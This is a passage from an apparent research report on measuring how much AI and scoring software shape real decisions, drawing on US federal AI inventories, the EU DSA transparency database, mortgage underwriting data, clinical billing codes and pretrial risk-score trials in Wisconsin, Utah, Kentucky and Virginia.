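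Anthropic suggests going back to people who sought personal guidance to find out what they did next. To measure influence, researchers would also need to know what those people would have done otherwise. They could ask some users which way they are leaning before Claude replies, then ask a month later what they decided. This would give only a rough estimate, because people also change their minds for other reasons and answering the first question might itself affect the decision.

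Starting from decisions would also supply the missing denominator. Suppose 1,000 ChatGPT users each list three serious decisions they made in the past month and allow researchers to search their logs. If 600 of the 3,000 decisions followed a conversation on the subject, AI was present in at least 20% of them. The true share could be higher because some users may have consulted another chatbot or relied on advice from someone who had. The estimate would apply only to people willing to take part, who may use ChatGPT for less sensitive matters than those who refuse.

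For decisions about other people, linking an organisation's chatbot logs to its case files would be most useful. A benefits office could check, for each claim, whether the caseworker consulted the chatbot, what it recommended and what the caseworker decided. That would give the presence and agreement rates for real decisions, along with their stakes. The office would have to protect claimants' privacy, and the linked records would still miss caseworkers who used a personal account on their phone.

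## Deployment, as purchases, inventories and public registers measure it

Chatbot logs miss software such as programs that score borrowers or flag suspicious claims. Organisations have to buy or build this software, and some governments require their agencies to declare it. Purchase records and declarations can identify a system and the office that runs it, but they seldom include how many decisions the system affects.

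### What a contract, a card payment and an inventory entry prove

In January 2026 the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The contract appeared in federal purchasing records. The agency's first inventory of AI uses, published in March, omitted the pilot, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers told the agency's inspector general that the project was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. In July, SBA (2026) announced that it was deploying Palantir's software in a new phase of its anti-fraud work.

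The contract revealed a system that the inventory had missed, but it shows only that the agency agreed to pay for something. The price could cover a trial on 200 loans or a check of every loan in the programme. An inventory entry would have listed the system's purpose, outputs and stage of development, but not the number of loans it flagged. A missing entry is very little evidence that an agency has no such system. Federal requirements for these inventories date from 2020, yet SBA officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they could not determine why the agency had published none before (GAO, 2026).

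Contract records also omit AI included in other products. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the federal purchasing rules, exempts common commercial software that has substantial functions besides AI. If the supplier of a personnel system adds a feature that ranks applicants, an agency could start using it without signing a contract for AI.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, uses its customers' payments to AI suppliers to estimate how many businesses use AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share at 46.6% for December 2025, compared with about 18% in the Census survey. Ramp has a good case against the survey's old question, because it quotes Census interviews in which people who had answered no turned out to use AI, for example in hiring. But Ramp's customers aren't a random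 sample of American firms, and they may well be keener on new software than most. Ramp also acknowledges that it probably misses businesses that get Google's Gemini free with other Google software, so its figure could be too low for its customers and too high for the whole economy.

Like adoption surveys, payment records also don't distinguish a lender that uses AI for advertising from one that uses it to approve loans.

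### The US federal inventory for 2025

Most US civilian agencies must send the Office of Management and Budget a list of their AI uses each year and publish what they can of it. The 2025 lists include 3,611 uses from 41 agencies. The agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning the AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects.

Many of the 3,611 were not in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register built from OMB's data file, gives the number at each stage:

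| Stage | Uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| Not stated | 338 | 9% |

Of the 3,273 uses with a known stage, 59% were pilots or at an earlier stage. The total number of uses is about three and a half times the number that agencies reported as fully deployed.

Published growth rates differ because they start from different counts for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses. Brookings reports 69%, which matches a starting count of 2,133, the figure in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The 1,757 figure is an early count. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* explains that several agencies missed the December 2024 deadline and OMB added their uses later. This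 makes 69% the better measure of growth in reported uses.

Even that overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research uses it previously left out and had not greatly changed how it used AI (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total grew by 51%. Other agencies may also have become more thorough, so the inventory doesn't show how much of the remaining growth came from greater use.

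### How agencies decide what is high-impact

Agencies apply the high-impact test to their own systems, and the results vary greatly. The Department of Veterans Affairs labeled 215 of its 367 AI uses (59%) high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services labeled only two of its 447, although Brookings counts 89 of that department's uses as supporting health and medical services. Some gap is expected because Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, but a gap this wide probably also means that the departments interpret the test differently.

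Between 2024 and 2025, OMB also narrowed its presumption from AI that could "control or significantly influence" a listed decision to AI that served as a principal basis for one. It shortened the list too. The appendix to the 2024 memo included choosing whom to audit financially, recommending child custody and detecting cheating by students, but the 2025 list does not. Such uses can still count as high-impact under the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do.

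Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two editions by agency and name to find the 32 downgrades mentioned earlier. More than half were made on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, and nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Another 175 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 kept the equivalent label in the later edition. Eight uses were upgraded, including some in medical diagnosis and health care billing.

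Those 32 are about 15% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match. About 144 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024 had no match in 2025. Some had probably ended, and others may have changed names. Not every agency gives its uses permanent identifiers, so the inventory doesn't show how many of the 144 kept running without the label.

Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category for AI that is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses but that they judged not to meet the definition. If these counted as high-impact, the 2025 share would be 15.4% rather than 12.3%, much closer to the 16.5% flagged in 2024. The comparison is rough because agencies could waive the presumption in 2024 too.

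Agencies have a reason to avoid labeling a use "high-impact". By April 2026, they had to stop any use with that label unless they had obtained a waiver or met several conditions, which included testing the use and assessing its effects. FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their inventories around that date, some adding detail and some removing the label from particular uses. The removals don't prove that agencies were evading the rules, because a deadline also prompts officials to check old entries.

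Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that officials would find it much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover far more systems, and if each one carried the full set of duties, agencies would have an even stronger reason to leave systems out. OMB could avoid this by recording whether AI is part of the process for every use and attaching duties only to some.

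### What the inventory leaves out

More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on risk, according to Brookings. AI Analytics, which counted all 445 high-impact uses, including pilots that didn't have to answer, found about 71% of entries blank for each safeguard. Agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445. A blank doesn't prove that an agency has no safeguard. At the FBI, though, none of the nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment when Hansen, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, reviewed the Justice Department's inventory before the April deadline.

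The inventory omits defence, intelligence and national security systems, which are exempt. According to Brookings, it also excludes any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that the Trump administration launched in 2025. The Justice Department acknowledged that its own inventory was incomplete and that it had withheld some information under disclosure law. Since the department uses AI mainly for law enforcement, the gaps may include decisions about people's liberty.

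The 2024 rules required agencies to publish totals for many of the uses they didn't list individually, including those at the Defense Department. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has no such requirement. It also lets agencies report 20 common kinds of use collectively, including prioritising emails, summarising long reports and writing first drafts, unless a use is high-impact. An official who decides a case from an AI summary may therefore be using a tool that appears in the inventory only under a general category.

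OMB also dropped two useful questions from its 2025 form. In *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), it had asked whether risky AI could carry out a decision with a significant impact without direct human involvement, which was the inventory's only direct question about delegation. It had also asked for contract numbers, which would have let analysts match inventory entries to purchases, but in 2025 it asked only for the vendor's name.

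### Registers in Britain and the Netherlands

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. It also includes algorithms that wouldn't count as AI. Its template has a heading for the frequency and scale of a tool's use, which the American form lacks, and others for human review and appeals. The answers are free text, so one department might give a yearly number of cases and another might write "daily".

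The British register's main weakness has been incomplete coverage. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025.

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, and it had several hundred entries by the start of 2025. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies contribute entries, many of which describe simple rule-based software. Entries typically explain an algorithm's purpose, its legal basis and the role of staff, but they don't have to include the number of cases.

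The Dutch register was many times larger than the British one, and the American inventory was larger still. These totals can't be used to rank the three countries by how much AI shapes official decisions, because they depend on who has to report, what counts as an algorithm and how many public bodies comply.

### New York City's hiring law

Private employers seldom have to declare their AI systems. New York City comes close to requiring it for automated hiring tools, under a law it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. In principle, anyone could count the published summaries to estimate how many employers use such tools.

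The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces the employer's discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that concludes its recruiters still exercise enough judgement publishes nothing, so it can't be distinguished, from what is published, from an employer with no tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked compliance with the law in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. This share does not show how many employers used AI in hiring, because an employer without a report might have had no tool, judged its tool exempt or broken the law. The investigators could not tell these cases apart from outside, a situation they call "null compliance".

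Official enforcement hasn't filled the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in the law's first two years, but that is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who receive no notice are unlikely to know that a tool assessed them.

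The federal inventory also relies on agencies to judge their own systems, but they must list even the systems they decide aren't high-impact, so the inspector general or a journalist can question the label. New York could get the same benefit if it required employers to register any software they use to score or rank applicants, and then decided which tools need an audit.

### One entry, ten cases or ten million

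Even a complete and honest inventory would have a more basic flaw as a measure of decisions, because it counts every entry equally, whatever the system's workload. Suppose an agency uses one AI system to help decide ten unusual permits a year and another to screen ten million benefit claims. If the agency retires the permit system, its inventory shrinks by half, but AI is still used in 99.9999% of the same decisions. If it instead lists the claims system separately for each of ten regions, its inventory grows from two entries to 11 without changing any decision.

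The "high-impact" label has the same problem. Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses include a tool that summarises clinical data, a call-centre voicebot and a system that detects unusual behaviour on computer networks. These differ greatly in how many people they affect and how directly, but each adds one to the total of 445.

A few published figures indicate scale. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot. The Energy Department publishes estimated licence counts for its common AI tools. These figures measure access, but an employee with a licence may never use it for a decision.

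Inventories are still worth improving, because they can identify both the kind of decision and the office responsible for it. An analyst can use an inventory to find the system that screens a particular benefit, then ask the office that runs it for its records. A survey might show only what share of agencies use AI, and chatbot logs might show only that many people ask about benefits. In 2025 the Social Security Administration listed 17 uses that support services and benefits, and the Justice Department listed 170 that support law enforcement. Brookings could trace the downgrades only because agencies had published both editions.

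Five extra numbers per entry would make an inventory far more useful. Here is how a benefits office might fill them in, with invented figures:

| Added field | Yearly figure |
|---|---|
| Decisions of this kind, with or without AI | 200,000 |
| Decisions with an AI output present | 150,000 |
| Outputs that took effect with no human review | 30,000 |
| Recommendations that an official reviewed | 120,000 |
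| Recommendations that the official rejected | 6,000 |

AI was present in 75% of these decisions. At least 15% were delegated, and the true share could be higher if some of the reviews were too slight to matter. Officials rejected 5% of the recommendations they reviewed, a share called the *override rate*. Analysts could calculate presence for a whole type of decision by adding up the first two rows across offices, as long as they counted a claim only once if it passed through two systems.

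A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high agreement rate, though a sudden fall from 20% to 5% would be worth investigating. To estimate how many decisions the tool changed, the office would still need to decide a random sample of claims without it.

Agencies could object that exact figures would be expensive to collect or would help fraudsters work out how closely officials check claims. Publishing ranges instead would address much of this. Even ranges would let an analyst avoid giving a system that handles fewer than 1,000 cases a year the same weight as one that handles more than a million.

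Agencies would need to start counting soon because they may not be able to reconstruct the numbers later. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Relying on its output in a decision may create one, but the guidance lets agencies destroy some of those records once they no longer need them.

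## Records that mark each decision as automated or not

Government inventories list systems but seldom include how many cases each one handles. In a few areas, organisations file a record of every decision that includes the part software played in it. Analysts can then calculate what share of each kind of decision was automated. The best examples cover restrictions on online content in the EU, mortgage applications in the US, and certain procedures that American doctors bill to insurers. None of these records shows what would have happened without the software.

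### Content restrictions in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted something the users posted. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the platform must also send this explanation, known as a statement of reasons, to a public database after removing any personal data. Platforms file statements when they delete a post, show it to fewer people, suspend an account or take a product off sale.

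On September 2, 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions in these statements as fully automated.

The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms, describes two compulsory fields on automation. The first records, as yes or no, whether automated means detected the content. The second records whether the decision itself was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The database rejects any statement missing either answer, so these fields have no blanks, unlike the US federal inventory.

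The label "fully automated" means that a decision was delegated to software, while "partially automated" or a record of automatic detection shows only that software was present. Platforms don't have to record what the software recommended to a human reviewer, so nobody can calculate how often reviewers agree with it.

The database also includes only decisions to restrict. If software scans a million posts and removes 1,000, the platform files 1,000 statements. If someone reports a threat and the platform leaves it up, that decision affects them too, but the database doesn't include it.

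Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post based on the Commission's monthly totals, found that Google Shopping alone accounts for the large majority of all statements since the database opened in September 2023. Almost all of these concern product listings that Google removed as outside the scope of its marketplace. Maynard warns that nearly any total across platforms effectively measures Google Shopping. The 43% therefore mostly reflects decisions about product listings, which usually matter much less than decisions about a loan or a job.

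The total also changes quickly. The European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page showed 10.7 billion statements for the six months to April 2025. By late June 2026 the Commission showed only 2.4 billion. The total then rose 57% in ten weeks to reach the September figure.

Social networks probably didn't cause these swings. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, counted 439 million statements from eight large social platforms in the four months from late September 2023, or about 110 million a month. The same eight filed about 105 million a month in the second half of 2025. So the 43% could rise or fall a lot because a few marketplaces cleared out their listings, even if no platform changed how it makes decisions.

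### What an audit of eight platforms found

The eight social platforms also publish their own moderation reports, with totals for each half-year. Since July 2025 the reports and the database have used matching categories, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* presents as a way to check one against the other. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this check for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements the eight platforms had filed.

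The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms. The two columns should match.

| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
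| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |
| **Total** | **624.70** | **793.63** |

If the reports are right, the database is missing about a fifth of these actions. That weakens its main advantage over other sources, which is that it should contain every decision of its kind. The gap also varies widely between platforms. Facebook's reported and filed figures are within 7% of each other, while YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions against users' content as it filed in the database.

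The platforms' answers about automation differ even more:

- TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated.
- Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation.
- Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated, although its report gives very high levels of moderation by automated means alone.
- X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated, although it had acted on almost all of the content the day it appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. Papaevangelou and Votta had found that automated decisions tend to be faster.

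The share of decisions counted as fully automated depends heavily on how platforms apply these labels. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up about 24% of the 630 million statements. If Pinterest had chosen "fully" wherever it chose "partially", the share would be at least 51%. If Facebook and Instagram had also marked every decision as fully automated, it would be at least 89%. The last assumption is extreme, since their parent company, Meta, employs human moderators, but it shows that the label is weak evidence of who made the decision.

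In most of the mismatches on automation, the platform reported more automation than its statements showed, and the gap was large for Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn. The database therefore probably understates how much social networks delegate. We can't conclude the same about the 43% figure, because the audit didn't cover Google Shopping or Amazon. The platforms also supplied both sets of figures, so even a perfect match would show only that a platform was consistent.

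### Mortgage applications in the US

American mortgage data cover a different stage of the decision process. Since 2018, most lenders have had to report which automated underwriting system they used on each application and what it recommended. The public data include the system's name but not its recommendation, so Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version for their study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025. The figures below come from their 2024 working paper.

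Lenders named an underwriting system for about 92% of applications for typical 30-year mortgages in 2018 and 2019. Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter, handled 63% of them. This is an unusually good measure of how often such systems are present, because it counts applications rather than lenders.

Bhutta and colleagues compared lenders' decisions with the system's recommendation in 8,975,213 applications, each with a recommendation from one of the three main government-related systems. They excluded very large loans and applications that the household withdrew or didn't complete. Lenders departed from the recommendation in 9% of cases. The table breaks this down per 1,000 applications, calculated from the paper's denial rates.

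| | Lender approved | Lender denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program recommended approval** | 871 | 65 | 936 |
| **Program did not** | 25 | 39 | 64 |
| **Total** | 896 | 104 | 1,000 |

Lenders' decisions matched the program's recommendations for 91% of applications, but agreement would be high even if lenders ignored the program, because most applications are easy to approve. A lender who denied 104 applicants at random would still match the recommendations about 85% of the time.

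Only 39 of the 104 denials matched the program's recommendation. In the other 65, the lender turned down someone the program would have accepted. In these data, the lenders were stricter overall than the program. They denied about 7% of the applicants it accepted, though they also approved about 40% of those it didn't.

Lenders departed from the program for several reasons:

- **New information.** The program works from the details on the application, while the underwriter checks them. An applicant's income may prove impossible to verify, or the property may be worth less than expected.
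- **Stricter standards.** Lenders apply their overlays even to loans that a government programme backs, because they may still face losses or lawsuits if the loan fails.
- **Explanations.** An underwriter may overlook a blemish in someone's credit history if the applicant can account for it.

The first of these isn't really a disagreement, because the program might also have changed its recommendation if someone had entered the corrected figures. An analyst who counted all 9% as humans overruling the software would overstate how often underwriters rejected its recommendations.

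The stricter standards seem to reflect real risk. Bhutta and colleagues matched 48 lenders to records of how their government-backed loans performed, and found that borrowers at stricter lenders were less likely to fall 60 days behind within a year. The difference was smaller, but still present, among borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and deposits, which suggests that the lenders' extra checks detected risk beyond those three factors.

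Lenders also disagreed with the program more often on applications from Black households (15%) than on those from white households (8%). The study found that differences in credit scores and other risk factors explain most of the racial gap in denials, but the program's recommendation was still a less reliable guide to the outcome for Black applicants, which a single national agreement rate would not show.

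These records do not measure delegation or influence. An underwriter makes the final decision, but no field shows how closely they read the file. We also cannot tell how many of the 39 matching denials the lender would have made without the program. The data only limit one kind of effect, since no more than 39 of the 104 denials could have come from following a negative recommendation. The program may have had a larger effect on approvals, by reassuring underwriters about applicants they would otherwise have refused.

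The denominator also omits would-be borrowers who never applied. Bhutta and colleagues compared applications with credit checks by mortgage lenders and found far fewer applications per check among people with low credit scores. Lenders may have discouraged many of them from applying. The figures are also at least seven years old, and Fannie Mae has since changed its program, for example by adding rent payments to the factors it considers.

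### Does an underwriting program count as AI?

The mortgage figures matter much less to this subject if underwriting programs aren't AI. The three main ones combine fixed rules about which loans are eligible with statistical models that estimate the risk of default. Whether that is enough depends on where an analyst draws the line:

| What counts as AI | Share of mortgage applications with AI present, 2018–2019 |
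|---|---|
| Any software that recommends a decision | About 92% |
| Only systems with a model fitted to past data | At least 88% |
| Only newer machine learning, such as neural networks | Unknown, possibly close to zero |

The 88% is the combined share of the three main systems. The last row is unknown partly because Fannie Mae lists the factors its program considers but doesn't publish the algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether the most widely used system in the market meets a definition based on technique.

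There is a good case for the narrow definition. People who ask how fast AI is taking over decisions usually mean recent systems, and a measure that was already at 92% in 2019 can barely rise as those systems spread. The broadest definition would also include a spreadsheet formula that compares an applicant's income with a minimum.

But a narrow definition makes the share depend on engineering choices that may not affect anyone. Suppose Fannie Mae replaced its statistical model with a neural network that gave the same recommendations. Under the narrow definition, the share of mortgage decisions involving AI would rise by up to 63 percentage points, although every household would get the same answer. For someone refused a loan, it matters more whether software shaped the decision than which kind of software it was.

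It is better to count all software that scores people or recommends decisions, and then split the total by technique. Forecasters interested in human control can use the total, and those interested in newer AI can use the count for newer techniques, but neither can use a single figure that doesn't state its definition.

The EU database records whether a decision was automated, not whether it used AI. Its "fully automated" decisions can include *hash-matching*, in which software compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known material. Papaevangelou and Votta note that platforms rely heavily on this method for terrorist and copyrighted content. Many people wouldn't call it AI, because the software only recognises copies of material already on a list. A fully automated decision by a model that classifies new posts as hateful would get the same label. The database has no field for technique,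 so nobody can work out how much of the 43% involved AI in the narrower sense.

### Billing codes for clinical AI

Medicine has no records as complete, but insurance claims are a partial substitute. American doctors bill for each procedure with a standard code, and a few codes are specific to AI. One covers diabetic eye screening in which software examines a photograph of the retina and reports whether it shows signs of disease. Other codes cover similar photographs that a person reads.

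Researchers can therefore calculate the share of readings that involved AI. In an invented example, if insurers received 100,000 claims for reading such photographs in a year and 10,000 had the billing code for the software, AI was used in 10% of the readings. Because the software reports a result without a doctor's interpretation, the code also comes close to recording that the reading was delegated to AI, though a doctor still decides how to treat the patient. The claim doesn't include what the software found or whether the doctor agreed with it.

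Billing codes miss most clinical AI, because a system appears in claims data only if someone can bill for it separately. A hospital that uses software to predict which patients will deteriorate generally pays for it out of its own budget. A radiologist who reads a scan with AI may bill under the same code as one who reads it alone. Claims data also leave out patients who pay for their own care, and they don't show when an insurer used its own software to decide whether to pay.

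A count of AI claims is therefore a minimum for AI use in medicine, and probably far below the actual amount. Growth in the count is also hard to interpret. When a new code comes into use, claims can rise from zero to thousands in a year because doctors have started billing for software they already had. The codes work best for tracking one procedure over time, with human readings of the same kind of image as the denominator.

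### Which other domains could copy these records

Both the EU database and the mortgage data depend on a legal duty to report every decision, a standard form, and a public authority that receives the reports. Billing codes have a standard form but no single recipient, because each insurer holds its own claims.

All of these records began for purposes other than measuring AI. Lawmakers created the mortgage data to fight discrimination, the DSA requires statements of reasons so that users can understand and challenge a platform's decision, and doctors use billing codes to get paid. In each case people already had to fill in a form, so adding information about software to it was much cheaper than creating a new reporting system.

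The easiest domains to add are therefore those where an authority already opens a standard file for each case, such as claims for unemployment and disability benefits, visa applications, tax audits, and health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. Three extra fields would cover most of the chain: which system produced an output for the case, what it recommended, and whether a person opened the file before the decision took effect. Together with the decision itself, these fields would give rates of presence and agreement and a minimum rate of delegation, but they would not measure influence.

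The wording of the third field matters because platforms interpret "partially automated" so differently. An auditor can check computer records to see whether someone opened a file. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions for the EU database and automatic checks of platforms' reports before publication. They also argue that rules need enforcement, and X's filings support this, since its answers in a compulsory field weren't believable.

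Authorities would need to keep the records long enough to show a trend. The Commission offers the EU database's daily files for only 18 months before moving them to an internal archive, and its public dashboard keeps totals for five years. A forecaster who wants to compare individual decisions in 2026 and 2030 would need to download the 2026 files while they are still public.

Hiring decisions would be much harder to track this way, because no authority receives a record of each job application. Collecting one from every employer would be a heavy burden, especially for small firms. An exemption like the one in the mortgage rules could reduce that burden. Lenders that made fewer than 500 loans in each of the previous two years don't have to report the newer fields, including the program's recommendation. Leaving out exempt lenders removed only 2.6% of applications from the data that Bhutta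 and colleagues used. Employment is less concentrated than mortgage lending, so a similar exemption would leave out a larger share of job applications. But a rule limited to employers that receive many thousands of applications a year could cover a large share of automated screening, because those employers have the most reason to use it.

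## Reliance and effect, as experiments and field studies measure them

The records described so far can show that an official agreed with a piece of software, but not what the official would have decided without it. To estimate that, researchers need comparable decisions that people made without the software's advice. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials' bail decisions matched a risk score's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when it was withheld, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

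### Four ways to find the missing comparison

Researchers mainly use four designs to compare decisions with and without advice, or with different advice.

| Design | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised display | Cases where officials see the advice and randomly chosen cases where they don't | Officials may learn from the advice in one case and apply it in the next |
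| Staggered introduction | Offices that already have the tool and offices still waiting for it | Something else may change in an office at the same time |
| Score cut-off | People just above and just below the score at which the advice changes | The result covers only people near the cut-off |
| Judgement before and after advice | One person's first and second answers on the same case | People who expect advice may answer differently the first time |

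A second weakness of the cut-off design is that everyone in the comparison has a score. Suppose a tool advises jail for offenders above a certain score and probation for those below it, and judges jail 46% of the people just above the line and 40% of those just below. The gap of six percentage points is the effect of advising jail rather than probation. If judges would have jailed 43% of both groups without the tool, then the tool raised the jailing rate by only three points just above the line and lowered it by three just below.

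Randomised display comes closest to measuring counterfactual influence, because the software assesses every case and chance alone decides which recommendations officials see.

### The same risk score in Wisconsin and Utah

The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges who decide whether to release people after an arrest. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is far simpler than current AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review research on such tools in *Man and Machine*, write that the PSA's developers seem to have fitted a standard statistical model and rounded the weights to whole numbers.

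In the trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. Staff gave the official a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. The official then chose between a signature bond, which releases someone on a written promise to return to court, and cash bail. In every case the official had a police affidavit about the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

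The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed an early batch of 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest. The percentages below come from their case counts.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
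| Matches when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Matches when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |

Officials moved towards the PSA's recommendations, becoming more lenient with people it rated as safe and stricter with those it rated as risky. The two shifts cancelled out, leaving exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, so comparing only the totals would miss the PSA's effect.

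The match rate rose by 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. By the bounds explained earlier, showing the recommendation changed between 5.6% and 55% of decisions. The true share is probably much nearer the bottom, since the top would require many officials to reject advice because they had seen it. The trial can't rule this out, however.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's table, however, 70% is how often decisions matched the PSA among officials who did not see it. This error could lead readers to infer heavy reliance on the PSA from decisions made without it.

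Ben-Michael and colleagues found that officials with the PSA made wrong decisions about as often as officials without it. They counted a decision as wrong if an official imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested again. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

The final results, reported by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, were similar. Decisions changed modestly overall and more for some risky groups. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when officials saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Yet 28% of people were involved in new criminal activity with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed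 court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at sorting people by risk in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Bail may also make little difference, since they estimate it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. Someone who had to pay $500 because of the PSA still received a different decision, which belongs in the count of AI-shaped decisions even if average crime and jail time stayed the same.

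A larger trial in four Utah counties, reported in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), allows a check on the size of the effect. It covered 9,855 first arrests and randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges made the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing or lawyers. They released 23.6% of people without cash bail when given the PSA and 18.3% when not.

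The two places look very different if one compares only how often judges agreed with the tool.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate, recommendation hidden | 69.9% | 42% |
| Match rate, recommendation shown | 75.5% | 48% |
| Difference | 5.6 points | 6 points |

Judges in Utah were much harsher than the PSA and rejected its advice about half the time, while officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more lenient than the PSA and rejected its advice about a quarter of the time. Showing the recommendation raised the agreement rate by almost the same amount in both places. An analyst who had only the agreement rates would have wrongly concluded that the PSA mattered far more in Dane County.

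### Mandates in Kentucky and Virginia

Trials last a few years and usually involve courts that agreed to take part. Researchers can also study what happens when a state legislature requires every judge to consider a score, but the effects are harder to isolate without random assignment.

Kentucky made a pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Judges were to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring a money bond, unless they saw a reason not to. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for this group by 37 points, to 100%. It rose four points instead, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the reform.

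Judges also varied widely around the statewide rate. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, while others almost never did. The median judge did so for 37%, departing from the default nearly two thirds of the time. Because the whole state changed at once, other changes in 2011 could explain part of the four points, and the later decline might be unrelated to the score. The mandate clearly did not make judges follow the recommendation, but it is harder to say how many decisions it changed.

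Better evidence comes from Virginia, where courts from the early 2000s used a risk score in sentencing to identify nonviolent offenders who could be diverted from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders whose scores just qualified them for a diversion recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

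They also compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. The score had no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders were incarcerated or for how long. Judges had become more lenient with low-scoring offenders and harsher with high-scoring ones, and the two changes cancelled out, as in Dane County. Judges seemed to use the score less over time.

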